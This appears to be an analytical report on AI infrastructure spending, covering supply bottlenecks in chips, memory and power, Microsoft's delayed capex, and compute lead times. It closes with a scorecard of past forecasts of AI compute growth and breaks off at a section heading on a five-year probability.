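Spending that a shortage has inflated can fall when the shortage ends. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that H100 rental prices passed $9 an hour in early 2023, more than three times their level in October 2026. If memory makes up 47% of cloud companies' capex this year, as TrendForce estimates, halving its price would cut the cost of the same equipment by almost a quarter. Total spending would then fall unless companies bought about 30% more equipment.

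### From the chip factory to the grid

Epoch AI estimates that expanding an existing chip fabrication plant, or fab, takes about two years, partly because machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new fab takes four to five years, including permits. If a company decided in December 2026 to expand a fab, the expansion would therefore add little output before late 2028.

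The next step is packaging, in which a manufacturer joins the processor to stacks of memory. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that growing bottlenecks in memory and packaging were affecting businesses' access to GPUs and the price of cloud computing. Expensive memory is also hurting other buyers. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licences fell 22% in the third quarter, which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attributed to the cost of memory and storage. As people buy fewer PCs, more of the world's memory can go to AI, so the supply for data centres can grow somewhat faster than total production.

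The finished chips need a building with power. According to Epoch, an ordinary large data centre takes one to two years to build, and the largest US power plants have taken two to six. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press commentary, lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, limits on the grid, and slow permits. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term. Spending need not fall as a result. If the plans would quadruple today's capacity, building half of the additions would still multiply it by 2.5. Many of the plans were also never firm, since first-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline.

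*AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October named power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as constraints alongside chips. Prices help show which constraint matters most. Contract prices for memory rose sharply in 2026 and Nvidia's sales kept rising, so components were still scarce. If a lack of finished sites were the only bottleneck, buyers would have chips with nowhere to put them and prices for chips and memory would weaken, which the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week, warns could happen. The best-documented delays involve sites, grid connections and networking equipment. Memory therefore looks like the main reason compute got more expensive, and unfinished sites the main reason some spending came late.

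Cloud companies also ration capacity when it is short. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, that Microsoft gave chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, ahead of its Azure cloud customers. Azure's 48% revenue growth therefore probably understates how much customers wanted to buy.

### Microsoft's missing $5 billion

Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its 2026 capex forecast in October shows how a construction delay affects reported spending. The company's capex includes finance leases, which normally count when the equipment becomes available for use, so a late site moves the whole amount to a later quarter. Some GPU contracts slipped to the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft also expects to spend over $50 billion in the last quarter of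 2026, according to Scott (2026), in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ*. On that schedule, Microsoft has postponed the $5 billion, about 3% of its plan for the year.

IREN, a neocloud with a site in Childress, Texas, was one of the late suppliers, according to a report by The Information summarised in 信報財經新聞's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*. Microsoft had agreed to pay $9.7 billion over five years for servers there. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Business Insider used satellite images to trace the shortfall to late construction by neoclouds.

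Microsoft may have caused part of the delay. IREN blamed a customer's design change and its suppliers' schedules, and CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN moved its revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027, only one or two months later.

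However, repeated delays can lead to cancellations. In October, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, mentioned delays to outside capacity on a third earnings call. That month Microsoft withdrew from a British site that the neocloud Nscale was developing, after the site's grid connection ran late. By November Microsoft was dropping some developments it considered risky and debating whether to sign new cloud agreements, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). Leaving a site doesn't lower Microsoft's total spending if the company spends the money elsewhere, which it has good reason to do because demand exceeds supply.

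Investors treated the delays as a problem for the neoclouds. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in IREN, CoreWeave and Nebius fell 45–47% between 30 September and 6 November, while Microsoft's rose 3.5%. The delays were only one reason for the fall, since investors already doubted the neoclouds' business model. Lower share prices make it harder for these companies to raise money, so a construction delay can lead to less building later.

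### Do longer lead times slow investment?

Epoch AI argues that growth in a developer's compute will slow because bigger projects take longer. It says nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and the increase would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors therefore prefer to fund a smaller increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one. Epoch AI also says that lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, grows with the size of the investment.

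| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

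The lead time rises by four to five years between a $30 million project and a $300 billion one, or about a year for each tenfold increase. In mid-2025 Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Epoch's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

The size of that delay comes mostly from the first part of the argument. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so the last project would take less than two years longer than the first. To lose five years, investors have to wait for each project to finish before starting the next, so that the delays add up. A simple formula roughly reproduces Epoch's date:

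years needed = *n* + *a* × *n*² ÷ 2

Here *n* is the number of years the growth would have taken on the old trend (5.3) and *a* is the lead time added per year of that growth (0.34 years). The result is 10.2 years, or late 2035. After five years, a developer's compute would be worth 13 times as much as at the start, compared with 52 times on the old trend. Even if Epoch is right, the argument implies slower growth rather than a fall.

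Epoch also says the increase per tenfold step might be four months instead of eight, although its main estimate is a year. With four months, the formula gives 2032.

So far investors haven't waited. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). If it does, its annual spending growth will have risen from 2.4-fold to 3.1-fold. Anthropic's spending also grew, from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to almost $10 billion in the third.

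Investors can learn something about returns before a new data centre opens. Anthropic increased its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 using capacity it already had, and investors could act on that immediately.

Developers have also found ways to avoid the wait. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch's table, a company spending that much would need two or three years to build. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, though Epoch considers that exceptional. Large sites can also start work before they are complete. Epoch first expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but its newer list shows it as the world's largest site by January 2028.

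Microsoft's experience better supports the part of Epoch's mechanism about lead times. In October 2025 Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% within a fiscal year and nearly double its data-centre footprint within two years, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later it still couldn't meet demand. Building takes time even when a company has the money and has decided to spend it. Investors may become more patient if revenue disappoints or lenders demand more evidence, and then Epoch's mechanism would start to work as described.

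### How long developers can outgrow the market

Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and OpenAI used nearly 15%.

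OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share therefore grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3, or a third, each year. The time until a group of developers would need all the world's compute is

years left = log(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ log(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

The table counts years from the end of 2025 and assumes that the developers' compute keeps quadrupling. It shows two growth rates for the world's compute, threefold and 2.5-fold. The second is the rate at which the computing power of chips sold has grown since 2024. The shares in the first two rows are midpoints of Epoch's estimates. The share in the third row, which adds xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta, is a sum of Epoch's figures.

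| Developers | Starting share | Half of all compute, world growth 3× | All compute, world growth 3× | Half of all compute, world growth 2.5× | All compute, world growth 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12% | 5.0 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Five largest | 40% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Developers can't use all the world's compute, since recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and scientists need some too. Growth would have to slow between the dates in the two columns, which for OpenAI and Anthropic together are early 2028 and the end of 2031. If all five developers grew this fast, they would reach the limit by early 2029 at the latest.

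After that, developers could keep quadrupling their compute only if total supply quadrupled too. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, spending on AI would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, nearly a quarter of US GDP. Epoch thinks growth like that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

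The slowdown for developers starts once they have taken most of the available capacity, so total spending need not slow at all. A forecaster also shouldn't apply OpenAI's growth rate to the whole industry, because part of that growth comes from outbidding other users. Epoch suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic caused the roughly 30% rise in GPU rents by May 2026.

### Local opposition

Residents and regulators have disrupted several large projects. The Week reports that Google halted two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and that slow local permits have left a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which a company uses to limit its liability when events outside its control prevent it from meeting a contract.

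Opposition of this kind mostly delays spending or moves it elsewhere. A company that loses a site can send its chips to another one with power, and may pay more in total for a worse location or its own generators. Total spending would fall below the previous year's only if refusals became so common that companies ran out of alternatives. They would then stop ordering chips they couldn't install, which would affect every supplier.

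### Calls to slow down and Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, AI leaders including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Chip makers' shares fell the most in the selling the following Monday, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), but the main index of semiconductor shares was still up nearly 60% for the year. One fund manager told Reuters that talk alone was no reason to worry, but that cancelled orders or construction deals would be.

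None of the four largest hyperscalers announced a cut in response to the September calls within six weeks, although they might not have had time to change their budgets. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan in late October, but said the reduction was due to late deliveries. At about the same time, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows its pace.

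On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on compute and infrastructure every six weeks. A three-month training run costing $500 million, like Grok 4's, would use about $250 million in six weeks, or 5% of the total, and a run four times as expensive would use only about a fifth.

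Anthropic also has to pay for capacity it has already contracted to rent, and it can use those chips to serve customers or run experiments while the training run is delayed. The delay would lower spending only if releasing the model later reduced revenue, and six weeks is probably too short for that to matter much.

Regulation could have a larger effect. Amodei's essay also proposes letting the government block risky training and making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Short waits would work much like Anthropic's own delay. Some investors expect safety rules to help investment, and one told Reuters that a credible framework would make long-term capex easier to finance.

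A lasting halt would be different. The five largest developers use about 40% of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI spent about half its compute budget on research in 2025. If the others do the same, a law that stopped all research computing at these developers would free a fifth of the world's compute for other uses. When the world's stock triples in a year, the new chips amount to twice the old stock, so the freed chips would replace about a tenth of that year's purchases. The developers would also stop buying new chips for research, which would remove another fifth of purchases.

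Purchases would then be about 30% below plan. If the plan was for capex to grow 60% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, capex would still be about 12% higher than in 2026. Lower chip prices or weaker expectations of future revenue could easily turn that small rise into a fall.

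## How past predictions have fared

Since 2018, forecasters have made many predictions about how fast AI compute, or spending on it, would grow. Most predictions about the largest single training run were too high, while most about the whole industry's spending were too low. Hardly anyone predicted when a fall would happen, so there is almost no record of how well people can forecast one.

### The scoring rule and the results

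Each prediction gets separate marks for direction, growth rate, level and reason. The direction is right if the quantity rose or fell as the forecaster expected. A growth rate is right if the predicted yearly multiple is within 20% of the actual one. A forecaster who said only that growth would slow is right if it did. A level is right if it is within 20% of the outcome for yearly spending, or within a factor of three for a training run's compute, because even good estimates of that compute can be off by that much. If the forecaster named a threshold and a date, the level is right only if the outcome crossed the threshold by that date. The reason is marked separately because a forecaster can predict the right number for the wrong reason.

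The oldest predictions concern OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In mid-2018 Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US House committee that the company expected this to continue for five years. Carey gave the trend at most 3.5 to 10 years. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that this growth rate would be hard to sustain. Alex Lyzhov found in 2021 that the trend had already ended, and CSET wrote in 2022 that it would end soon if it hadn't already.

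Later predictions are mostly about dollars. Some are in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, grades its own forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) describes Wall Street's forecasting record, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* provides a simple trend line.

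| Prediction | Direction | Growth rate | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2018: compute trend lasts five more years | Right | Too high | Over 1,000 times too high | Right about hardware |
| Carey, 2018: trend ends within 3.5–10 years | None given | Right | No run neared the ceiling | Not the cause |
| Garfinkel: growth is hard to sustain | None given | Right | None given | Partly right |
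| Lyzhov, 2021: trend has ended | None given | Right | None given | None given |
| CSET, 2022: trend breaks by about 2025 | Right | Right | None given | Mostly wrong |
| CSET, 2022: progress relies less on added compute | Right | Too low | None given | Wrong |
| State of AI Report, 2023: a $1bn run within a year | Right | Too high | Not reached | Unclear |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: a $1bn run by 2027 | Right | Right so far | Open | Trend roughly held |
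| Aschenbrenner, 2024: $500bn invested in 2026 | Right | Right | Too low | Partly right |
| Dean, 2025: $400bn in 2025, $600bn in 2026 | Right | Slightly low | 2025 right, 2026 too low | Mostly right |
| Analysts, early 2024 and early 2025: about 20% growth | Right | Too low | Too low | Wrong |
| Epoch AI, February 2026: $770bn in 2026 | Right | Right | On course | Trend held |

Every forecast that gave a direction predicted a rise and was marked "right", so those marks are weak evidence of skill. The forecasts' growth rates and reasons are more informative.

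### Five more years of the 2018 trend

"We expect this to continue for the next 5 years," Brockman told the committee. He said it would take only proven hardware, without quantum or optical computers. Doubling every 3.4 months would increase the compute used in the largest run about 200,000-fold in five years. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero, the largest run at the time, at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the prediction implied a record of around 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2023. The record-holder then was GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if we work back from Dean's comparisons, less than a thousandth of the predicted size.

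The actual growth rate is harder to determine because estimates of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, the starting point, differ. The record grew 2.6 times a year if measured from OpenAI's figure and almost eightfold a year if measured from Epoch AI's much lower one. Both rates are well below the 11.5 times a year that Brockman expected to continue. Brockman was right about hardware, though, since developers achieved this growth with ordinary GPUs and TPUs.

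Brockman's prediction was about compute, not spending, but Carey called it bold because, by Carey's estimates, private companies would be unable to afford that much compute before the five years ended. A training run that matched the prediction in 2023 would have cost more than $20 billion, while GPT-4's cost about $40 million.

Carey estimated that the trend would have to end sometime between early 2022 and mid-2028, and it did end before mid-2028. But Carey expected it to end because training runs would become too expensive, and no run has come near the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could pay. GPT-4 cost 1/500 of that amount, and Grok 4, two years later, cost 1/40. Something else slowed growth first, and Epoch AI tentatively suggested that it may have been the need to build large dedicated clusters.

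Carey's limit was only an upper bound, and it held. It was also easy to satisfy, because a slowdown for any reason before 2028 would have been enough. Someone who used it to predict when companies would run out of money would have been wrong, because the slowdown came without a shortage of money.

Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion than OpenAI from the same data. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Garfinkel compared AI with drug development, where researchers treat steady output from exponentially rising spending as bad news. He argued that if nothing major changed, AI progress would slow "pretty soon" and the results would be underwhelming.

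The prediction was right about compute but wrong about progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025. Garfinkel had allowed for major changes, and one did happen when companies became willing to pay far more for compute. Arguments about sustainability depend on assumptions about how much people will pay, and in 2018 almost everyone's assumptions were too low.

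In 2021, Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest runs had less than doubled in three years, after doubling about ten times in the previous three. This seemed to confirm the pessimists' view. Returning to the old trend would have taken a run 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023, with more than 60 times GPT-3's compute. The old trend would have required far more by then, so Lyzhov was right that it was over. But anyone who thought the pause meant growth had ended would have been wrong within two years. Since 2020 the largest language models' compute has grown about fivefold a year, which is still fast, though slower than the old trend's 11.5-fold.

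Even the pause is doubtful, because part of it may come from how researchers counted AlphaGo Zero's compute. On the figures available in 2021, GPT-3 used just under twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If Epoch's later figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much.

### CSET's line past US GDP

In January 2022 CSET calculated what the 3.4-month trend would cost if it continued. It used the rental price of Google's TPU v3 chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (the work a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day). It assumed that the chips always ran at their advertised top speed, which lowers the estimated cost. This put GPT-3 at about $1.65 million, although CSET thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate. CSET deliberately kept its estimates low so that nobody could accuse it of exaggerating how soon the money would run out.

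On that trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have been trained with just over a million petaFLOPS-days. The table shows the cost of staying on the trend after that, assuming constant compute prices.

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | CSET's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
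| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | Finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | One year of the Apollo program |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | US GDP |

CSET put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, nearly three times Berg and Ho's figure for NASA's peak. Because the trend is so steep, this difference moves the date by only five months. Cheaper chips delay the last date by at most 11 months, too little to sustain the trend. CSET concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, "if it hasn't done so already."

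On CSET's trend line, the largest AI training run would cost as much as US GDP by June 2026. That date has passed, and the largest known run cost about $500 million, or roughly 1/60,000 of GDP. Goldman Sachs puts all AI investment in the United States this year at about 1.8% of GDP. It would be unfair to call the projection a failed forecast, because CSET drew the line to show, correctly, that the trend couldn't continue.

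CSET's prediction also came late, since much of the break it predicted had happened before it was published, as CSET itself suspected. CSET wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but by its own figures GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days when the trend called for 20,000. Nvidia researchers had estimated in 2021 that a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days. If someone had released such a model that October, it would have been a year behind the trend.

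Chip supply was another of CSET's three reasons. CSET estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would need all of them for three years. CSET assumed that data centres, which brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, also received 37% of the units it sold. Data-centre chips cost much more than gaming chips, so the estimate was too high, as CSET admitted. Dean later put 2023's total output at the equivalent of three million H100-sized chips. CSET's error here also hardly matters to the argument, since demand on the trend grows tenfold in 11 months.

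The remaining reason was that huge models cause congestion in the data passing between processors. In 2021 Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model, was trained on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. Some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further, but by 2024 the leading training systems had about 100,000 H100 GPUs.

CSET did much better when it estimated the needs of one particular model instead of extending the trend. It used OpenAI's published equations to calculate that training a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days, so the estimate was within a factor of two, which is very good for a model that didn't exist yet. The cost estimate was five times too high, partly because renting chips costs more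 than the value they lose during training.

CSET concluded more broadly that future progress would rest far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on "massive increases in compute usage." It expected researchers to concentrate on particular applications, citing the protein-folding system AlphaFold, which needed only a few weeks on 16 TPUs. It suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as the coding tool Codex. It advised governments to fund the training and recruitment of researchers rather than simply try to outspend rivals on compute.

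That conclusion has not held up well. According to Dean, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in mid-2022, only months after CSET published. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the big cloud companies' capex rising from $131 billion in 2021 to $777 billion in 2026. CSET correctly predicted that compute would keep growing and would "slow rather than end abruptly", but it drew the wrong conclusion from that slowdown. Developers could not sustain growth of 11.5 times a year, but they could still increase compute five times a year, and they did.

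CSET was right that algorithms would matter more, but it treated efficiency and extra compute as alternatives. Finding better algorithms turned out to need a lot of compute too. Transformer reports that AI companies use large amounts for experiments to find out which training methods work.

### A billion dollars for one model

In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that some group would spend over $1 billion training a single large model within a year. In 2024 it counted the prediction as a miss, with the comment "Not quite yet — let's give it another year." Two years later, the most expensive training run has still cost only about $500 million, at least among those whose size outsiders can estimate.

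Whether the prediction missed depends on what counts as the cost of training, which the State of AI Report doesn't appear to have specified. The leading training systems of 2024 cost $4–5 billion to buy, so the prediction would be a hit if the whole purchase price were charged to one model. With amortised costs, all of OpenAI's final training runs that year came to only about $500 million combined, according to Epoch AI.

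Another prediction on the same 2023 list was that financial institutions would launch debt funds to pay for GPUs. The graders marked it as another miss in 2024 because they found "no debt route yet". By late November 2026, companies had issued $599 billion of AI-related debt in a year. The prediction was broadly right but too early, and it would still have been useful to anyone planning five years ahead.

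Of the 69 predictions that the State of AI Report has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The 48% hit rate is of little use for judging forecasts of compute spending, since most of the predictions are about research, politics or products. Some of the grading is also generous. A 2020 prediction of the first 10-trillion-parameter model counts as a hit because Microsoft showed it could train models of that size.

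In December 2024, a speaker on the All-In podcast thought it realistic that training a model would cost $100 billion in two or three years. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks the podcast's forecasts, left this one open; it runs until December 2027. The highest known training cost would have to rise 200-fold in a year to reach $100 billion, and even the full purchase price of the system planned for Abilene in 2026 is only $22–28 billion.

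Cottier and colleagues more carefully projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the measured rate, according to Epoch AI's summary. Grok 4 was ahead of that pace in July 2025. A year later, according to Poleg, the record was only about ten times GPT-4's cost, which means it had roughly doubled each year since March 2023. That growth is slightly slower than the measured rate but within the margin of error. Whether a run passes $1 billion by 2027 depends on the cost doubling again, which may already have happened without being disclosed.

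### Forecasts of the industry's total

Aschenbrenner's essay projected that AI investment would rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Many readers found this far-fetched. Stock Alarm, a service for investors, reports that investors have since used the essay to justify bets on a trillion-dollar cluster.

So far, Aschenbrenner's forecast has been too low. Epoch AI describes AI capex in 2026 as approaching $1 trillion a year, about twice his figure. The rough minimum for the four largest hyperscalers, $470–490 billion, is closer to his figure but excludes Oracle, the neoclouds and every Chinese company.

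Aschenbrenner's growth rate was about right. His figures imply that spending would grow by a factor of 1.8 a year from 2024 to 2026, and the four companies' capex grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. His starting point of $150 billion seems to have been too low, because Dean estimates that the world spent $270 billion on AI data centres in 2024. He was only partly right that fast-growing AI revenue would justify the investment, because revenue has grown fast but companies have also had to borrow much more.

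In April 2025, Dean forecast AI data-centre spending of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The 2025 figure looks reasonable. The four largest companies spent $416 billion on capex of every kind, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and other companies' AI spending would offset some or all of the non-AI spending in that total. The 2026 figure looks too low, and the industry may reach $1 trillion about a year earlier than forecast.

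Dean's numbers also show how much a forecast's score can depend on which of its figures is checked. Dean expected the chips made in 2025 to equal 11 million H100s, at a total cost of $25,000 each. That comes to $275 billion, well below the $400 billion in the same table. For the leading company's compute bill, one table has $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026, and another has $16 billion and $40 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, close to the higher figure, and has committed to about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). The 2026 commitment is about 25% more than Dean's higher figure for that year and 67% more than the lower one.

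The reasoning behind the totals has mostly held up. Dean made separate forecasts of how many chips factories could make and how much each chip would improve, and expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later counted about 20 million. Dean also expected the cost of each H100 equivalent to fall by a fifth in 2026. Soaring memory prices worked against that decline, which may explain part of the shortfall in dollars.

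AI 2027 did much worse on single training runs. It predicted that a leading company would finish a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, eight times the compute of Grok 4, which is still the largest known run. Early this year, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest run as a possible exception. Its best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The project was grading its own work, but it was critical elsewhere, judging that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace across all its numerical predictions.

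Dean's forecast is the clearest example of the split in the scorecard. Dean got the budget nearly right but the largest training run wrong, because the company at the centre of the forecast could triple its spending in a year without tripling the size of its largest run.

### Analysts who kept expecting a slowdown

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' estimates implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by roughly 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs. Platformonomics puts the increase in 2025 at 66%.

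Individual estimates from early 2025 were also too low. Fierce Network's *Alphabet, Microsoft can’t keep up with cloud demand* (2025) quotes an analyst who put expectations for the year at about $315 billion, before Amazon had announced its plans. The four largest companies alone spent nearly a third more than that. Converge Digest reported that Dell'Oro, a research firm that tracks data centres worldwide, expected spending to grow by more than 30%. It grew by 57%, to $726 billion. Dell'Oro had also expected yearly spending to reach $1 trillion by 2029, but a year later it moved that date up to 2026, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026).

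Forecasts made further in advance had larger errors. According to Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, by late 2025 analysts expected $518 billion of capex in 2026, 65% more than they had expected at the start of the year. The earlier figure must have been about $314 billion, and the four companies' current guidance for 2026 is about 2.3 times that. Barton writes for an investment firm, which has its own reasons to think the market underestimates AI, but readers can easily check the arithmetic against company guidance.

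Estimates for the 2027 fiscal year have risen even more, by an average of 183% across five companies, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). Analysts' early estimates for these companies were apparently too low even in normal times.

Analysts' main mistake was assuming that growth would soon return to normal. In December 2025 they expected yearly growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter it was 84%. They also based their forecasts on the companies' own plans, raising them after each announcement, and those plans were too low. In January 2026 the four largest companies expected to spend about 12% less that year than they now expect to. Part of the extra spending covers higher memory prices, so analysts underestimated spending by more than they underestimated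 computing power.

A simple trend line did better than analysts and the companies themselves, who expected less spending. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capital spending at five companies had grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release and that another year at that rate would bring it to $770 billion. By August, the companies' spending for the first half of the year plus analysts' estimates for the second half came to $799 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter and that actual spending was $156.1 billion. Epoch made that projection midway through the quarter, so it was a weak test of forecasting ability.

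Goldman's strategists also compared AI spending with earlier technology booms, relative to the size of the economy, and estimated that 2026 spending could exceed the $527 billion analysts then expected by as much as $200 billion. The resulting $727 billion is within the range of the four companies' current guidance, but Goldman gets only partial credit because it offered the figure as an upper estimate, not a forecast.

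Doubters' predictions have been hard to score. Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech's AI Splurge Worries Investors* (2024) reported in July 2024 that investors were increasingly worried that the big technology companies were spending too much. Capex and research together had come to about $357 billion in a year. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' capex in a single quarter has since reached 84% of their total for all of 2024. That growth doesn't prove the investors wrong, because their worry came without a date or an amount, and a company can spend too much for years before it stops.

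### Recurring errors, and a record from one boom

Forecasters often used the largest training run as a proxy for total spending. In 2018 and 2022, people correctly showed that one run couldn't keep growing so fast, but a run is a small part of a developer's budget and a tiny part of the industry's. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while the record for a single run rose about tenfold.

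An outdated starting figure can also make forecasts too low, but in one survey it explained only part of the error. The AI Digest asked 421 people, most of whom expected AI to transform the world within 15 years, to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have given only $19.2 billion, because revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

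Nearly all of these results come from the same boom, so they are weak evidence that forecasters should simply raise their forecasts. Analysts' misses in 2024, 2025 and 2026 aren't three independent tests, because the same few companies, with the same customers and suppliers, produced all three. In Vanguard's series, capex rises in five of the six years from 2021 to 2026, so someone who predicted a rise every January would have been right five times without knowing anything about AI.

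The exception is 2023, when capex fell from $159 billion to $154 billion. Those figures cover all the companies' investment, not just AI, so spending on AI may still have risen. But the fall came in the year GPT-4 was released, only a year before capex grew by more than 50%, and none of the predictions in the scorecard was about it.

Correcting forecasts for errors made during the boom could make them less accurate when the boom ends. In 2024 and 2025, actual capex was about a third higher than analysts had forecast at the start of the year, so a forecaster might now raise every analyst estimate by a third. If analysts again predicted 20% growth and capex instead fell by 20%, their estimate would be 50% too high and the corrected one would be 100% too high.

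## Turning the evidence into a five-year probability

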